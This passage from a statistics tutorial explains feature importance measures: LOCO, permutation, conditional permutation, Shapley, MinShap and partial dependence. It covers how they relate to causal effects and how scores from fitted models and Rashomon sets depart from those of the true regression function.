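The association function and the effect function both average f* over the other features, with X_j fixed at x. The association function uses the distribution of those features among cases with X_j = x, while the effect function uses their distribution in the whole population. The two functions are equal if X_j is independent of the other features.

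Their first example is the one with two binary features that agree in 80% of cases and f* = x1. For the noise feature X2, the association function is the two averages found earlier, 0.2 at X2 = 0 and 0.8 at X2 = 1. For the effect function, we ignore the dependence between the features and use the population share of cases with X1 = 1, which is one half, so the function is 0.5 at both values of X2.

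The second example keeps the same features but changes the regression function to f* = 5x1 − 3x2. For instance, X1 = 1 could mean that a patient is severely ill, X2 = 1 that the patient takes a drug, and Y could be the change in a symptom score over a month. Severe illness adds 5 points to the average change, and the drug subtracts 3. Doctors give the drug mainly to severely ill patients.

| | Without the drug (X2 = 0) | With the drug (X2 = 1) |
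|---|---|---|
| f* for mild illness | 0 | −3 |
| f* for severe illness | 5 | 2 |
| Share severely ill | 20% | 80% |
| Association function | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 |
| Effect function | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 |

The drug is a signal feature, and the average outcome is 3 points lower with it at either level of severity. Patients with and without the drug still have the same average outcome overall, because the drug is also a proxy for severe illness. This adds 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points to the difference between the two groups, which exactly cancels the 3-point reduction.

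The drug and the outcome can be dependent even when the association function is constant, because that function, like f*, depends only on average outcomes. If there is no random error, untreated patients have outcomes of 0 (80%) or 5 (20%), and treated patients have outcomes of 2 (80%) or −3 (20%). Both distributions have mean 1 and variance 4, but they are mirror images of each other.

Fröhlich and colleagues prove that a noise feature always has a constant effect function. Changing a noise feature doesn't change f* at any value of X₋j, so it doesn't change the average either. The argument requires every combination of x and X₋j to be possible, because f* is undefined at impossible combinations. For example, the effect function does not exist when one feature is an exact copy of another.

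The converse of the theorem is false. In the XOR example, the rises and falls in f* cancel out, so the effect function is 0.5 at both values. A constant effect function therefore means that the average over the population does not change, but f* may still rise in one part of the population and fall in another.

### From regression to causes

The word "effect" in "marginal effect function" does not by itself mean a causal effect. The running example shows why the joint distribution cannot supply one. At least three processes produce exactly the same distribution, with ρ = 0.9 and f* = x1:

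- X2 is an imprecise measurement of X1, and X1 affects Y. Changing X2 would do nothing to Y.
- X2 affects X1, which affects Y. Raising X2 by one unit would raise Y by 0.9 on average.
- An unmeasured variable affects both X1 and X2, and X1 affects Y. Changing X2 would again do nothing.

X2 is a noise feature in all three cases.

In the second process, X1 is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. If salt intake affects a health outcome only through blood pressure, and the data include both, then salt intake is a noise feature, even though eating less salt would improve the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a mediator that exactly equals its cause, which makes the mediator a noise feature too. When the mediator also varies for other reasons, as it does here, it is still a signal feature.

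The effect function does not help in this case. It equals E[X1] = 0 at every value of X2, because it averages over the existing distribution of blood pressure without accounting for how blood pressure would respond to a change in salt intake.

The effect function does sometimes have a causal meaning. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the partial dependence plot, a common way of plotting a fitted model, uses the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment for estimating causal effects. Applied to f*, the formula gives the marginal effect function, which equals E[Y | do(X_j = x)] if the other features meet two conditions. The tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* also sets out these conditions. First, X_j must not affect any of the other features, which excludes mediators. Second, those features must block every back-door path, a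 chain of causal links between X_j and Y that begins with an arrow into X_j. In the simplest case, this means the data include every common cause of X_j and Y.

The drug example meets both conditions if severity is the only common cause of treatment and outcome and the drug does not affect recorded severity. The effect function then correctly shows that giving everyone the drug would lower the average outcome from 2.5 to −0.5. If nobody recorded severity, the drug would be the only feature, and the regression function would equal 1 with or without it. The drug would then be a noise feature even though it affects the outcome.

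A hidden common cause can also make a feature predictive even when it has no causal effect. Suppose an unmeasured U is standard normal, X equals U plus independent noise of variance 1, and Y = U + error. With X as the only feature, f*(x) = x/2. Dropping X raises the optimal squared error by 0.5, but changing X would not change Y. Similarly, in data without a record of smoking, nicotine stains on the fingers would predict lung cancer, but washing them off would not prevent it.

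The same happens when the outcome causes the feature. Zhao and Hastie describe a teacher who estimates how many hours pupils studied from their grades. Grade is a signal feature for hours studied, but giving a pupil a few extra points would not change how long they had studied. Economists call one version of conditional mean dependence "Granger causality in mean". It holds when the past of one time series improves predictions of another's mean beyond what the other's own past allows. Despite the name, a hidden common cause can produce it even when neither series affects the other.

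Zhao and Hastie applied the back-door reading to data on 506 suburban areas of Boston, to see how air pollution affects house prices. They had to assume that pollution does not influence any of the other measured features, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that these features block every back-door path. The curves from three kinds of model suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 (in parts per 10 million, according to the paper's figure), and then fall. The curves could not show whether the fall was causal or came from common causes missing from the data, and Zhao and Hastie left the question open.

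### Randomised features

Randomisation removes the need for such assumptions about common causes. If chance alone decides each person's value of X_j, the people who receive the value x are representative of everyone. Their outcomes therefore have the distribution that the whole population would have if everyone received x:

P(Y | X_j = x) = P(Y | do(X_j = x))

Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal independence and the absence of an intervention effect are then equivalent for the values of X_j that people can receive in the experiment. This equivalence concerns only the marginal relationship. If a trial randomises salt intake and then records blood pressure, salt intake could still be a noise feature in a regression of the outcome on both, even though the trial shows that salt intake affects the outcome.

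Signal status is more informative when all the other features come before the treatment. Lundborg and colleagues note that if these features include every common cause, a binary treatment is signal exactly when it changes the average outcome in some subgroup. Such a treatment can still have no overall effect. In the XOR example, if X1 is a randomly assigned treatment, it changes every person's outcome, but half the population has an outcome of 1 whether everyone or no one receives it.

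X1 is therefore causally irrelevant by Raskutti and colleagues' definition. However, their simulation summary lists features of this kind as causally relevant, which fits a different definition, where the other features stay fixed while X_j changes. Zhao and Hastie use this second definition for causal importance. Under it, the treatment in XOR has an effect and salt intake has none, because salt acts only through blood pressure. Causal researchers call the effect in the first definition the total effect and the effect in the second the direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence plots display a form of direct effect on a model's output, so a reader who wants the total effect needs a different plot.

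Which effect matters depends on the decision. Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments that switch off one gene and record the activity of the others. One gene may affect another only through intermediate genes, and they argue that the direct effect is often more useful for choosing drug targets. In other settings, the association comes entirely from an indirect effect. Zhao and Hastie recall a model that predicted fewer deaths among pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The regression function describes outcomes under that policy, and it would no longer hold if the hospital used it to justify treating asthma patients less urgently.

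The table compares the main cases under the assumptions that the feature in the third row causes the change in spread, that both XOR inputs cause the outcome, and that neither input affects the other. "Effect" means a total effect on the distribution of Y.

| Feature | Signal (dropping it raises optimal squared error) | Marginally dependent | Conditionally dependent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
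| Imprecise measurement of a signal feature | no | yes | no | no |
| One of two fair XOR inputs | yes | no | yes | no |
| Feature that changes only the outcome's spread | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cause that acts only through a measured mediator | no | yes | no | yes |
| Feature that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Drug in the example above, severity unmeasured | no | yes | yes | yes |

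## What importance scores measure when the regression function is known

Importance scores for the same feature can disagree because the model is poor, the sample is small, or the scores measure different things. To isolate the third cause, suppose an analyst knows f* and the joint distribution of the features exactly. Each score is then a fixed number determined by its definition, so any remaining disagreements come from differences in what the scores measure.

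### The formulas

The loss is squared error throughout. Permutation importance is the rise in risk when X̃_j, the value from a randomly chosen case, takes the place of X_j while the other features stay as they are:

permutation importance = E[(Y − f*(X̃_j, X₋j))²] − E[(Y − f*(X))²]

Conditional permutation importance has the same formula, but X̃_j comes from a randomly chosen case with the same values of the other features. For example, it replaces a patient's blood pressure with that of another patient who has the same age, weight and medical history.

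LOCO compares f* with the best predictor that does not use X_j:

LOCO = E[(Y − E[Y | X₋j])²] − E[(Y − f*(X))²]

Shapley importance starts from the predictive value of a set of features S. This is the amount by which the best predictor that uses only S improves on the best constant prediction:

v(S) = Var(Y) − E[(Y − E[Y | X_S])²] = Var(E[Y | X_S])

For a single feature, v is its standalone predictive value. To compute Shapley importance, put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and note how much v rises when feature j joins. The average rise over all p! orders is

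Shapley importance = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In every order the rises add up to the variance of f*(X), so the Shapley scores do too.

The formula requires v for every set of features, or 262,144 sets for 18 features, so software approximates it. SAGE, a common approximation, computes v(S) from a single model by averaging its predictions over the features outside S. If the model is f* and the averaging uses the distribution of those features given X_S, the average is E[Y | X_S], and SAGE gives the value in the formula above. Another version of SAGE ignores the dependence between the features and can give different scores.

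The permutation formulas simplify when the model is f*. After the replacement, the miss is

(Y − f*(X)) + (f*(X) − f*(X̃_j, X₋j))

When we square this and take expectations, the cross term vanishes, because Y − f*(X) has mean zero given X and X̃_j carries no further information about it. The rise in risk is therefore

E[(f*(X) − f*(X̃_j, X₋j))²]

This is the mean squared change in f* when the feature takes its new value. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) states the identity for a perfect predictor, but the derivation also holds when the outcome contains random error.

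In conditional permutation, the old and new values of the feature are independent draws from the same distribution, given the other features. The mean squared difference between the two resulting values of f* is twice their conditional variance, so conditional permutation importance equals 2E[Var(f*(X) | X₋j)]. LOCO, the rise in optimal risk derived in the previous section, equals E[Var(f*(X) | X₋j)], so conditional permutation importance is twice LOCO for any f*.

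The factor of two arises because a random draw is a worse guess than the mean. If the analyst averaged the predictions over m redraws before computing the loss, the factor would be 1 + 1/m. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, point out that LOCO estimates the total Sobol index, which engineers already used to study computer simulations. They propose a modified form of conditional permutation that estimates the same index.

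### A linear regression function

Suppose that f*(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βpxp. Replacing X_j by X̃_j changes f* by βj(X̃_j − X_j), so the formulas become

permutation importance = 2βj² Var(X_j)

conditional permutation importance = 2βj² E[Var(X_j | X₋j)]

LOCO = βj² E[Var(X_j | X₋j)]

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive the corresponding results for linear models fitted by least squares. All three scores grow with the feature's variance, so the same coefficient produces higher scores in a population where the feature varies more. Conditional permutation and LOCO count only the part of that variance that the other features cannot predict.

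This difference can reverse a ranking. Hooker and Mentch use a function of ten features in which X1 to X5 have coefficient 1 and X7 has coefficient 0.5. Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. X1 and X2 have a correlation of about 0.9, and the other features are independent.

| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (correlated with X2) | 1 | 0.167 | at most 0.017 |
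| X3 (independent) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| X7 (independent) | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Permutation importance ranks X1 level with X3 and well above X7. LOCO ranks X1 below X7, even though X1's coefficient is twice as large, because X2 can replace most of what X1 contributes. Hooker and Mentch note that dividing a feature's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict corrects for this. The correction recovers βj² in a linear model but is not exact for other functions.

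When f* is linear, half of a feature's permutation importance equals the LOCO that feature would have if it were independent of all the others. Borgonovo and colleagues equate this quantity with a "decorrelated" LOCO proposed by Verdinelli and Wasserman.

The scores agree much better when the features are independent and f* is a sum of separate functions of each feature. LOCO, Shapley importance and standalone predictive value are then equal, and both permutation scores are twice as large. Independence alone is not enough, as the example f* = √0.75·x1 + x2x3 with independent standard normal features shows. LOCO is 0.75 for X1 and 1 for X2, whereas Shapley importance is 0.75 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. Removing either X2 or X3 loses the whole product, so LOCO assigns the product's full variance to each of them, while Shapley importance splits it equally between them.

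### The running example

In the running example, f* = x1, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ = 0.9. The other feature explains 81% of the variance of X1, leaving a variance of 0.19 unexplained.

| Score | X1 | X2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone predictive value | 1 | 0.81 | How much does the feature reduce squared error if it is the only one available? |
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | How much does f* change, in mean square, if the feature takes a random value and the other stays fixed? |
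| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 | How much does f* change if the new value comes from a case with the same other feature? |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | How much worse is the best prediction without the feature? |
| Shapley | 0.595 | 0.405 | How much does the feature reduce squared error on average over all orders of adding features? |

Each Shapley score averages a variable's contribution over the two orders in which X1 and X2 can be added. If X1 goes first, it contributes 1 and X2 adds nothing. If X2 goes first, it contributes 0.81 and X1 adds the remaining 0.19. The scores are therefore (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 for X1 and (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405 for X2. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the general values, 1 − ρ²/2 for X1 and ρ²/2 for X2.

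Each row would suit a different decision. A clinic that can afford only one test should look at standalone value, which shows that X2 is a reasonable substitute for X1. If the clinic already runs both tests and wants to drop one, it should look at LOCO, which shows that X2 is unnecessary. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley importance when several correlated measurements capture the same underlying quantity and the analyst has to divide the credit among them.

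The permutation score of 2 for X1 measures how strongly f* depends on X1, not how much predictive value X1 has. The variance of f* is 1, so predicting the population mean for every case would raise the risk by only 1. Shuffling X1 raises it by 2 because each prediction then uses the X1 value of an unrelated case. The permutation score would be 2 at any correlation below 1, while LOCO for X1 would fall from 1 at ρ = 0 to about 0.02 at ρ = 0.99.

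### Redundant pairs

LOCO can be close to zero for two features that together determine the outcome. Let f* = ½x1 + ½x2, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.99. Removing either feature raises the optimal risk by only ¼ × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.005, because the other is an almost perfect replacement. Removing both raises it by 0.995, the entire variance of f*, so low LOCO scores for two features do not justify discarding both.

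Neither the LOCO scores nor their sum shows this. Hooker and Mentch advise removing pairs of features together and note that no score for a single feature contains the joint importance. In this example, each feature has a permutation importance of 0.5 and a Shapley importance of 0.4975, so both measures indicate that the features matter.

Redundancy is also a problem for Shapley scores. In an example from Cho and Joseph, p features are exact copies of one another and each receives a share of 1/p, which approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Suppose a data set contains ten copies of one measurement and one copy of a second, independent measurement, and the two measurements affect the outcome equally. Each of the ten copies would have a tenth of the Shapley importance of the single feature. A researcher who compared the features one by one would conclude that the duplicated measurement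 hardly mattered.

For exact copies, permutation importance does not exist as a property of the population. It requires values of f* outside the support, where the equivalent formulas for f* disagree, so each formula gives different scores:

| Formula for f* | Permutation, X1 | Permutation, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½x1 + ½x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1000x1 − 999x2 | 2,000,000 | 1,996,002 |

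### Shapley credit for noise features

X2 has a Shapley score of 0.405 in the running example even though f* does not depend on it. Features further removed from the outcome can also get credit. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X1 has variance 1, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and Y is X3 plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. Given X3, X1 and X2 add no information about Y, so they are noise features. The table shows what each feature contributes in each order of adding the features.

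| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

The two noise features together receive 7/18 of the total, or 39%.

A noise feature can have a positive Shapley score even when it predicts nothing by itself. In the example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen with f* = zw and a proxy Q for Z, both the standalone value and the LOCO of Q are zero. Q still improves prediction when W is available and Z is not, which happens in one of the six orders. With ρ = 0.9, Q contributes 0.81 in that order, so its Shapley score is 0.81/6 = 0.135.

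Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Cho and Joseph consider it undesirable that a feature can earn a positive score through correlation alone. In their most extreme example, f* = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, and X3 has correlation 0.9 with X1. X3 receives 20% of the Shapley total, although leaving it out would raise the optimal risk by only 0.00000019. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply in effect that sharing credit with a proxy is not an error, because the proxy carries predictive information when the other feature is missing. Their argument justifies the score as a division of predictive information, but not as evidence that f* depends on every feature with a positive score, which is how many scientists would like to use it.

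Cho and Joseph prefer a different division, proportional marginal effects, which earlier work had introduced. With two features, this rule divides the total in proportion to their LOCO scores. In the running example these scores are 0.19 and 0, so X1 receives everything. In the three-feature example, the share of X3 falls from 20% to 0.00005%. The rule also has a weakness. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, each receives half, but if X2 differs from X1 by even slight random variation, X1 receives everything. Shapley scores change smoothly as the correlation approaches 1.

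Zheng and Raskutti take the minimum of the contributions instead of the average and call the score MinShap. In the chain, MinShap is 0 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3, the same as LOCO. If the features satisfy a condition called null monotonicity, MinShap is zero exactly when LOCO is zero. The condition requires that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR violates it, and MinShap is zero for both inputs even though both are signal features.

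The drug from the previous section also violates the condition. Its standalone value and MinShap score are both zero, although adding it to severity improves prediction considerably. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that the outcome causes none of the features and that no dependence cancels out exactly. The features must also include every cause they share with the outcome, because a hidden one can make a feature useful only in combination with another.

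### Partial dependence and cancellation

The partial dependence curve of f* is the marginal effect function from the previous section, E[f*(x, X₋j)]. For a linear f* it is a straight line with slope βj. To get a single number, analysts often take the variance of the curve over the population. For a linear f* this variance is βj² Var(X_j), which is half the permutation importance.

For other functions the curve can be flat even though f* depends strongly on the feature, because rises and falls cancel, as they did for XOR. Raskutti and colleagues give the example f* = x1x2, where the features are independent and X2 has mean zero. The curve for X1 is x × E[X2] = 0 at every x. If both features are standard normal, LOCO is 1 for each and permutation importance is 2.

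The cancellation depends on the population as well as on the function. If X2 had mean 3, the curve for X1 would be 3x, even though f* would not change. The curve can therefore be flat at one hospital and steep at another where patients respond to treatment in the same way but have a different average value of X2.

Plotting each case separately reveals the problem. Hooker and Mentch describe individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one line per case. Each line shows how f* would change with X1 if that case's other features stayed fixed, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. For f* = x1x2, the lines are straight and pass through the origin with different slopes, some positive and some negative.

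### What a zero proves

The table lists the scores for features from the examples so far, and for the feature in the flood example that changed only the spread of the outcome. It leaves out conditional permutation importance, which is always twice LOCO.

| Feature | Standalone | Variance of curve | Permutation | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 in the running example | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 |
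| Either member of the redundant pair | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.4975 |
| X1 in f* = x1x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The drug, with severity measured | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Proxy Q in f* = zw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Feature that changes only the spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LOCO is zero exactly when the feature is noise, as the previous section showed, and the same is true of conditional permutation importance.

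A zero permutation importance also proves that the feature is noise. If replacing X_j with a random value never changes the prediction, the prediction must be a function of the other features alone. This holds whichever formula the analyst uses for f*. A positive score proves that the feature is signal only if every combination of feature values the shuffle can produce is possible. Ewald and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. Y is independent of X1, X2 is a copy of X1, and the prediction formula is x1 − x2, which equals 0, the best prediction, in every possible case. Shuffling X1 makes it differ from X2 and raises the risk from 1 to 3, so X1 has a permutation importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

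A zero Shapley score is stronger evidence that a feature is noise than a zero LOCO score is. Adding a feature can never make the best prediction worse, so no contribution to v is negative, and if the average contribution is zero, every contribution is zero. The feature is then noise and doesn't help predict the mean outcome, whichever other features are available. A positive score shows only that the feature helps when added to some set of features, possibly the empty one. John and colleagues would call such a feature strongly or weakly relevant. Shapley methods that use a different v can have negative contributions, so a zero score may come from cancellation.

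A standalone value of zero means only that the mean outcome is the same at every value of the feature when the other features are ignored. A flat partial dependence curve means only that the population average of f* does not change as the feature varies. In the rows for f* = x1x2 and the drug, a signal feature has a standalone value of zero, and in the f* = x1x2 row its partial dependence curve is also flat.

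A feature with any zero score in the table could still affect the spread of the outcome. A zero LOCO score would rule this out if it were computed under log loss, with the true conditional distribution in place of f*. Ewald and colleagues prove the same for conditional permutation importance. They obtain a comparable result for plain permutation importance only by assuming that the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among cases with the same outcome.

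### Ten known mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues compared eleven methods on simulated data from ten mechanisms. Each mechanism has 18 features. Six follow the structure in the table, and the other twelve are independent standard normal variables unrelated to the outcome. They used seven data sets for each mechanism at each sample size (50, 500 and 5,000).

| Mechanism | How the six structured features relate to the outcome |
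|---|---|
| Linear | The mean is a sum of the six features |
| Quadratic | The mean is a sum of their squares |
| Products | The mean is a sum of products of three pairs |
| Parity | As for products, but only the signs of the features count, as in XOR |
| Proxies | The mean depends on three features, each of which has a highly correlated proxy |
| Hidden causes | Unmeasured variables affect both the features and the outcome |
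| Chains | Each of two chains has three links, and the mean depends only on the last |
| Redundant pairs | The mean depends on the average of each of three nearly identical pairs |
| Quadratic proxies | The mean depends on the squares of three features, and the other three are noisy versions of those squares |
| Changing spread | Three features determine the mean and three the spread |

Raskutti and colleagues computed permutation importance and partial dependence from the true function to avoid errors from a fitted model, but they couldn't do this for every method. LOCO, SAGE and MinShap require the best prediction from many subsets of features, so they estimated these predictions with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. For the quadratic proxies, they deliberately allowed only linear predictors. MDI needed a fitted tree. Some disagreements in the results therefore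 come from how the scores are defined and others from estimation, and the population formulas help to tell them apart.

They measured each method's performance by the share of its total importance that went to irrelevant features, calculated separately under several definitions of irrelevance. The results below are for continuous outcomes and a sample size of 500, and the same trends appeared at 5,000.

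Correlation with the outcome missed the signal features in the quadratic, product and parity mechanisms because their population correlations are zero. LOCO found the quadratic features but missed the products and parities because the boosted trees had failed to learn the interactions, not because of how LOCO is defined. In the product mechanism, for example, the mean is three times the sum of the products, so the population LOCO of each structured feature is 9, a third of the variance of f*. MinShap also scored zero for all the structured features in these two mechanisms, but it would do so even with perfect estimates, because null monotonicity fails.

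Permutation importance performed well on the products and parities, as its formula predicts. Variance of the partial dependence curve also performed well, which is surprising because these curves are flat in the population. The likely explanation is how the comparison scaled the scores. In a sample of 500, the average of a standard normal feature typically differs from zero by about 0.04, which gives its partner's curve a slight slope. The variance of such a curve is about 0.02, compared with a permutation importance of 18. The true function does not depend on the other twelve features, so their curves are exactly flat and the structured features receive the entire total score, although that total is tiny. The structured features' curves would look almost flat to an analyst who plotted them.

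In the proxy mechanism, correlation gave high scores to proxies that f* does not depend on. It did not distinguish them from the signal features at any sample size, because both are associated with the outcome. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial counterpart, brought the proxies' scores to zero and separated them from the signal features more clearly as the sample grew. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, including the three signal features. The signal features' population scores are positive but small because each has a close substitute, and taking the minimum of many noisy estimates lowers the result further.

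SAGE did worse than every other method on the chains, where it credited the earlier links. Even in the population, these links help predict the outcome when all the later ones are missing, as in the chain from Zheng and Raskutti. Correlation also gave the earlier links high scores, while MinShap, which used the same sets of features as SAGE, gave them no credit. But if each link causes the next, a scientist looking for causes of the outcome would want to find the earlier links, and the SAGE and correlation scores would be more useful for that than MinShap's.

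LOCO gave little importance to either member of the redundant pairs. Their small population scores were about as large as the estimation errors for the twelve unrelated features, so they could not be distinguished from noise. Permutation importance gave high scores to both members. Strictly speaking, both are signal features, because they are not exact copies. Raskutti and colleagues, however, count the second member of each pair as irrelevant to prediction, and by that standard the permutation scores look mistaken.

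## How a fitted model's scores depart from the regression function

An analyst who doesn't know f* has to compute importance scores from a fitted model f̂. These scores can differ greatly from those of f* even when f̂ predicts almost as well as f*, because two functions with nearly the same predictions can have very different scores.

### Three targets of a score

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who has data on 918 patients and wants to learn how heart disease relates to medical and social indicators. A random forest predicts slightly better than logistic regression (a squared error of 0.125 against 0.130), so she computes importance scores from the forest. She then wonders whether a forest fitted to other patients would give similar scores, and whether the scores hold for patients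 in general.

Her questions correspond to the three targets Burk and colleagues distinguish. Let S(g) be a feature's importance when the scoring rule is applied to a function g over the whole population.

- Model importance, S(f̂), describes one fitted model.
- Learner importance, E[S(f̂)], is the average over all the samples of a given size that the analyst could have drawn, with a new model fitted to each.
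- Population importance, S(f*), describes the regression function.

The three can differ a lot, even for linear regression. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, derive the permutation importance of a feature in any linear model, whether or not the model is correct. In the running example, Y = X1 + error, the formulas for a fitted model b1x1 + b2x2 are

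permutation importance of X1 = 2b1(1 − ρb2)

permutation importance of X2 = 2ρb2(1 − b1)

Suppose ρ = 0.99, the error has variance 1, and the analyst fits the model by least squares to 100 cases. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.7, so one sample might well produce the model 0.3x1 + 0.7x2.

| Target | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model 0.3x1 + 0.7x2 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Least squares, averaged over samples of 100 | about 3 | about 1 |
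| f* | 2 | 0 |

Least squares is unbiased here, since the coefficients average 1 and 0 over many samples, but the noise feature still has an average score of about 1. Its score depends on the product of b2 and 1 − b1. When the features are highly correlated, a sample that overestimates one coefficient usually underestimates the other by a similar amount, so the product is positive in most samples. With 10,000 cases the average score would fall to about 0.01.

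Molnar and colleagues prove that, under squared error, conditional permutation importance scores are unbiased if the learning procedure is unbiased. They note that this does not generally hold for plain permutation importance, and the table gives an example where it fails.

### Model error and estimation error

The difference between a computed score and the population importance has two parts:

computed score − S(f*) = [S(f̂) − S(f*)] + [computed score − S(f̂)]

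The first bracket is the model error, and the second is the estimation error. For the model 0.3x1 + 0.7x2, the model error in X2's score is 0.97. More test cases and more shuffles reduce only the estimation error, so they would give a more precise estimate of 0.97.

Molnar and colleagues split the model error further by averaging its square over training samples:

E[(S(f̂) − S(f*))²] = (E[S(f̂)] − S(f*))² + Var(S(f̂))

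The first term is the squared bias of the learning procedure's scores, and the second is their variance from sample to sample. Refitting the model on new samples reveals the variance but not the bias, because the analyst doesn't know f*.

Most analysts have only one data set, so they refit the model on overlapping parts of it. The refitted models resemble one another more than models from separate samples would, so the estimated variance is too small. Molnar and colleagues simulated this with linear models, trees and forests, using 15 refits each time. With bootstrap samples, nominal 95% intervals for permutation importance contained the learner importance only 25% to 68% of the time. A standard correction raised this to between 67% and 99%. When every refit had fresh data, coverage was 94% or 95%. Even those intervals were for learner importance, so an interval that is accurate for the average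 forest can still miss S(f*).

### Why accuracy does not protect the reader

A model with almost the lowest possible risk can still have scores that are not close to the right ones. The table shows four models for the running example with ρ = 0.99. Excess risk is a model's risk minus the risk of f*, which is 1.

| Model | Excess risk | Permutation, X1 | Permutation, X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (equal to f*) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
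| ½x1 + ½x2 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| x2 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 0.02 | 7.96 | 1.98 |

The second model has a risk only half a percent above the minimum, yet it gives the noise feature almost the same score as the signal feature. The excess risk is small because the model differs from f* by ½(x1 − x2), and X1 and X2 are nearly equal in almost every case. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, tends to produce models like this by spreading a coefficient over correlated features.

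A test set would rarely reveal the problem. Even an analyst comparing the candidates x1 and ½x1 + ½x2 directly would need about 3,200 test cases for the expected difference in their losses to be twice its standard error.

A model can also give no importance to a feature that matters, as the third model does when it ignores the only signal feature. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) gives a practical example. A researcher looking for racial bias in a data set may fit an accurate model that doesn't use race, because home address and medical history carry the same information. Race then has zero importance in that model, even if the outcomes depend on it.

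### Sets of equally good models

Fisher and colleagues suggest examining all the accurate models instead of one. They choose a class of models, such as all linear functions, and a reference model with good predictions. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose risk is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance in the set. (They usually express importance as a ratio of losses, but the approach works for differences too.)

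In the running example, among all linear models with excess risk up to 0.005, the importance of X1 ranges from 0.505 to about 4.49, and that of X2 from just below zero to 0.495. The upper limit for X2 is ρε/(1 − ρ), which equals ε when ρ = 0.5 but 99ε when ρ = 0.99. When the features are highly correlated, models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores.

If the lower end of the range is well above zero, every accurate model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is near zero, none of them relies on it much. A wide range that includes zero, like the one for X2, doesn't settle whether the feature is important. A single score of 0.495 would hide that uncertainty.

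The range must contain S(f*) if the class contains f*, because f* has the lowest risk and so belongs to the Rashomon set. Otherwise, the analyst must assume that some model in the set gives the feature the same importance as f* does. Fisher and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting linear models to data from increasingly curved functions. At moderate curvature, their intervals for the range still had the intended coverage of S(f*), while ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail. But their intervals were two to four times as wide. At high curvature both kinds failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

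Computing a whole Rashomon set is difficult, and much of the later work makes it faster for particular classes of model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the best small decision tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. The rank correlation was −0.22 on a bank data set and 0.02 on the anneal data set, so the single best tree was almost useless as a guide to the larger set. When the ranking came from the best 100 trees instead of the single best, its correlations with the ranking from the 10,000 rose to 0.64 and 0.59. An analyst may not need the full set to see that one tree's ranking is unrepresentative.

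A related method, the Rashomon importance distribution, computes importance across the Rashomon sets of many resampled data sets, so it also accounts for changes in the set from sample to sample. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) speeds up this method, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends it to unmeasured features.

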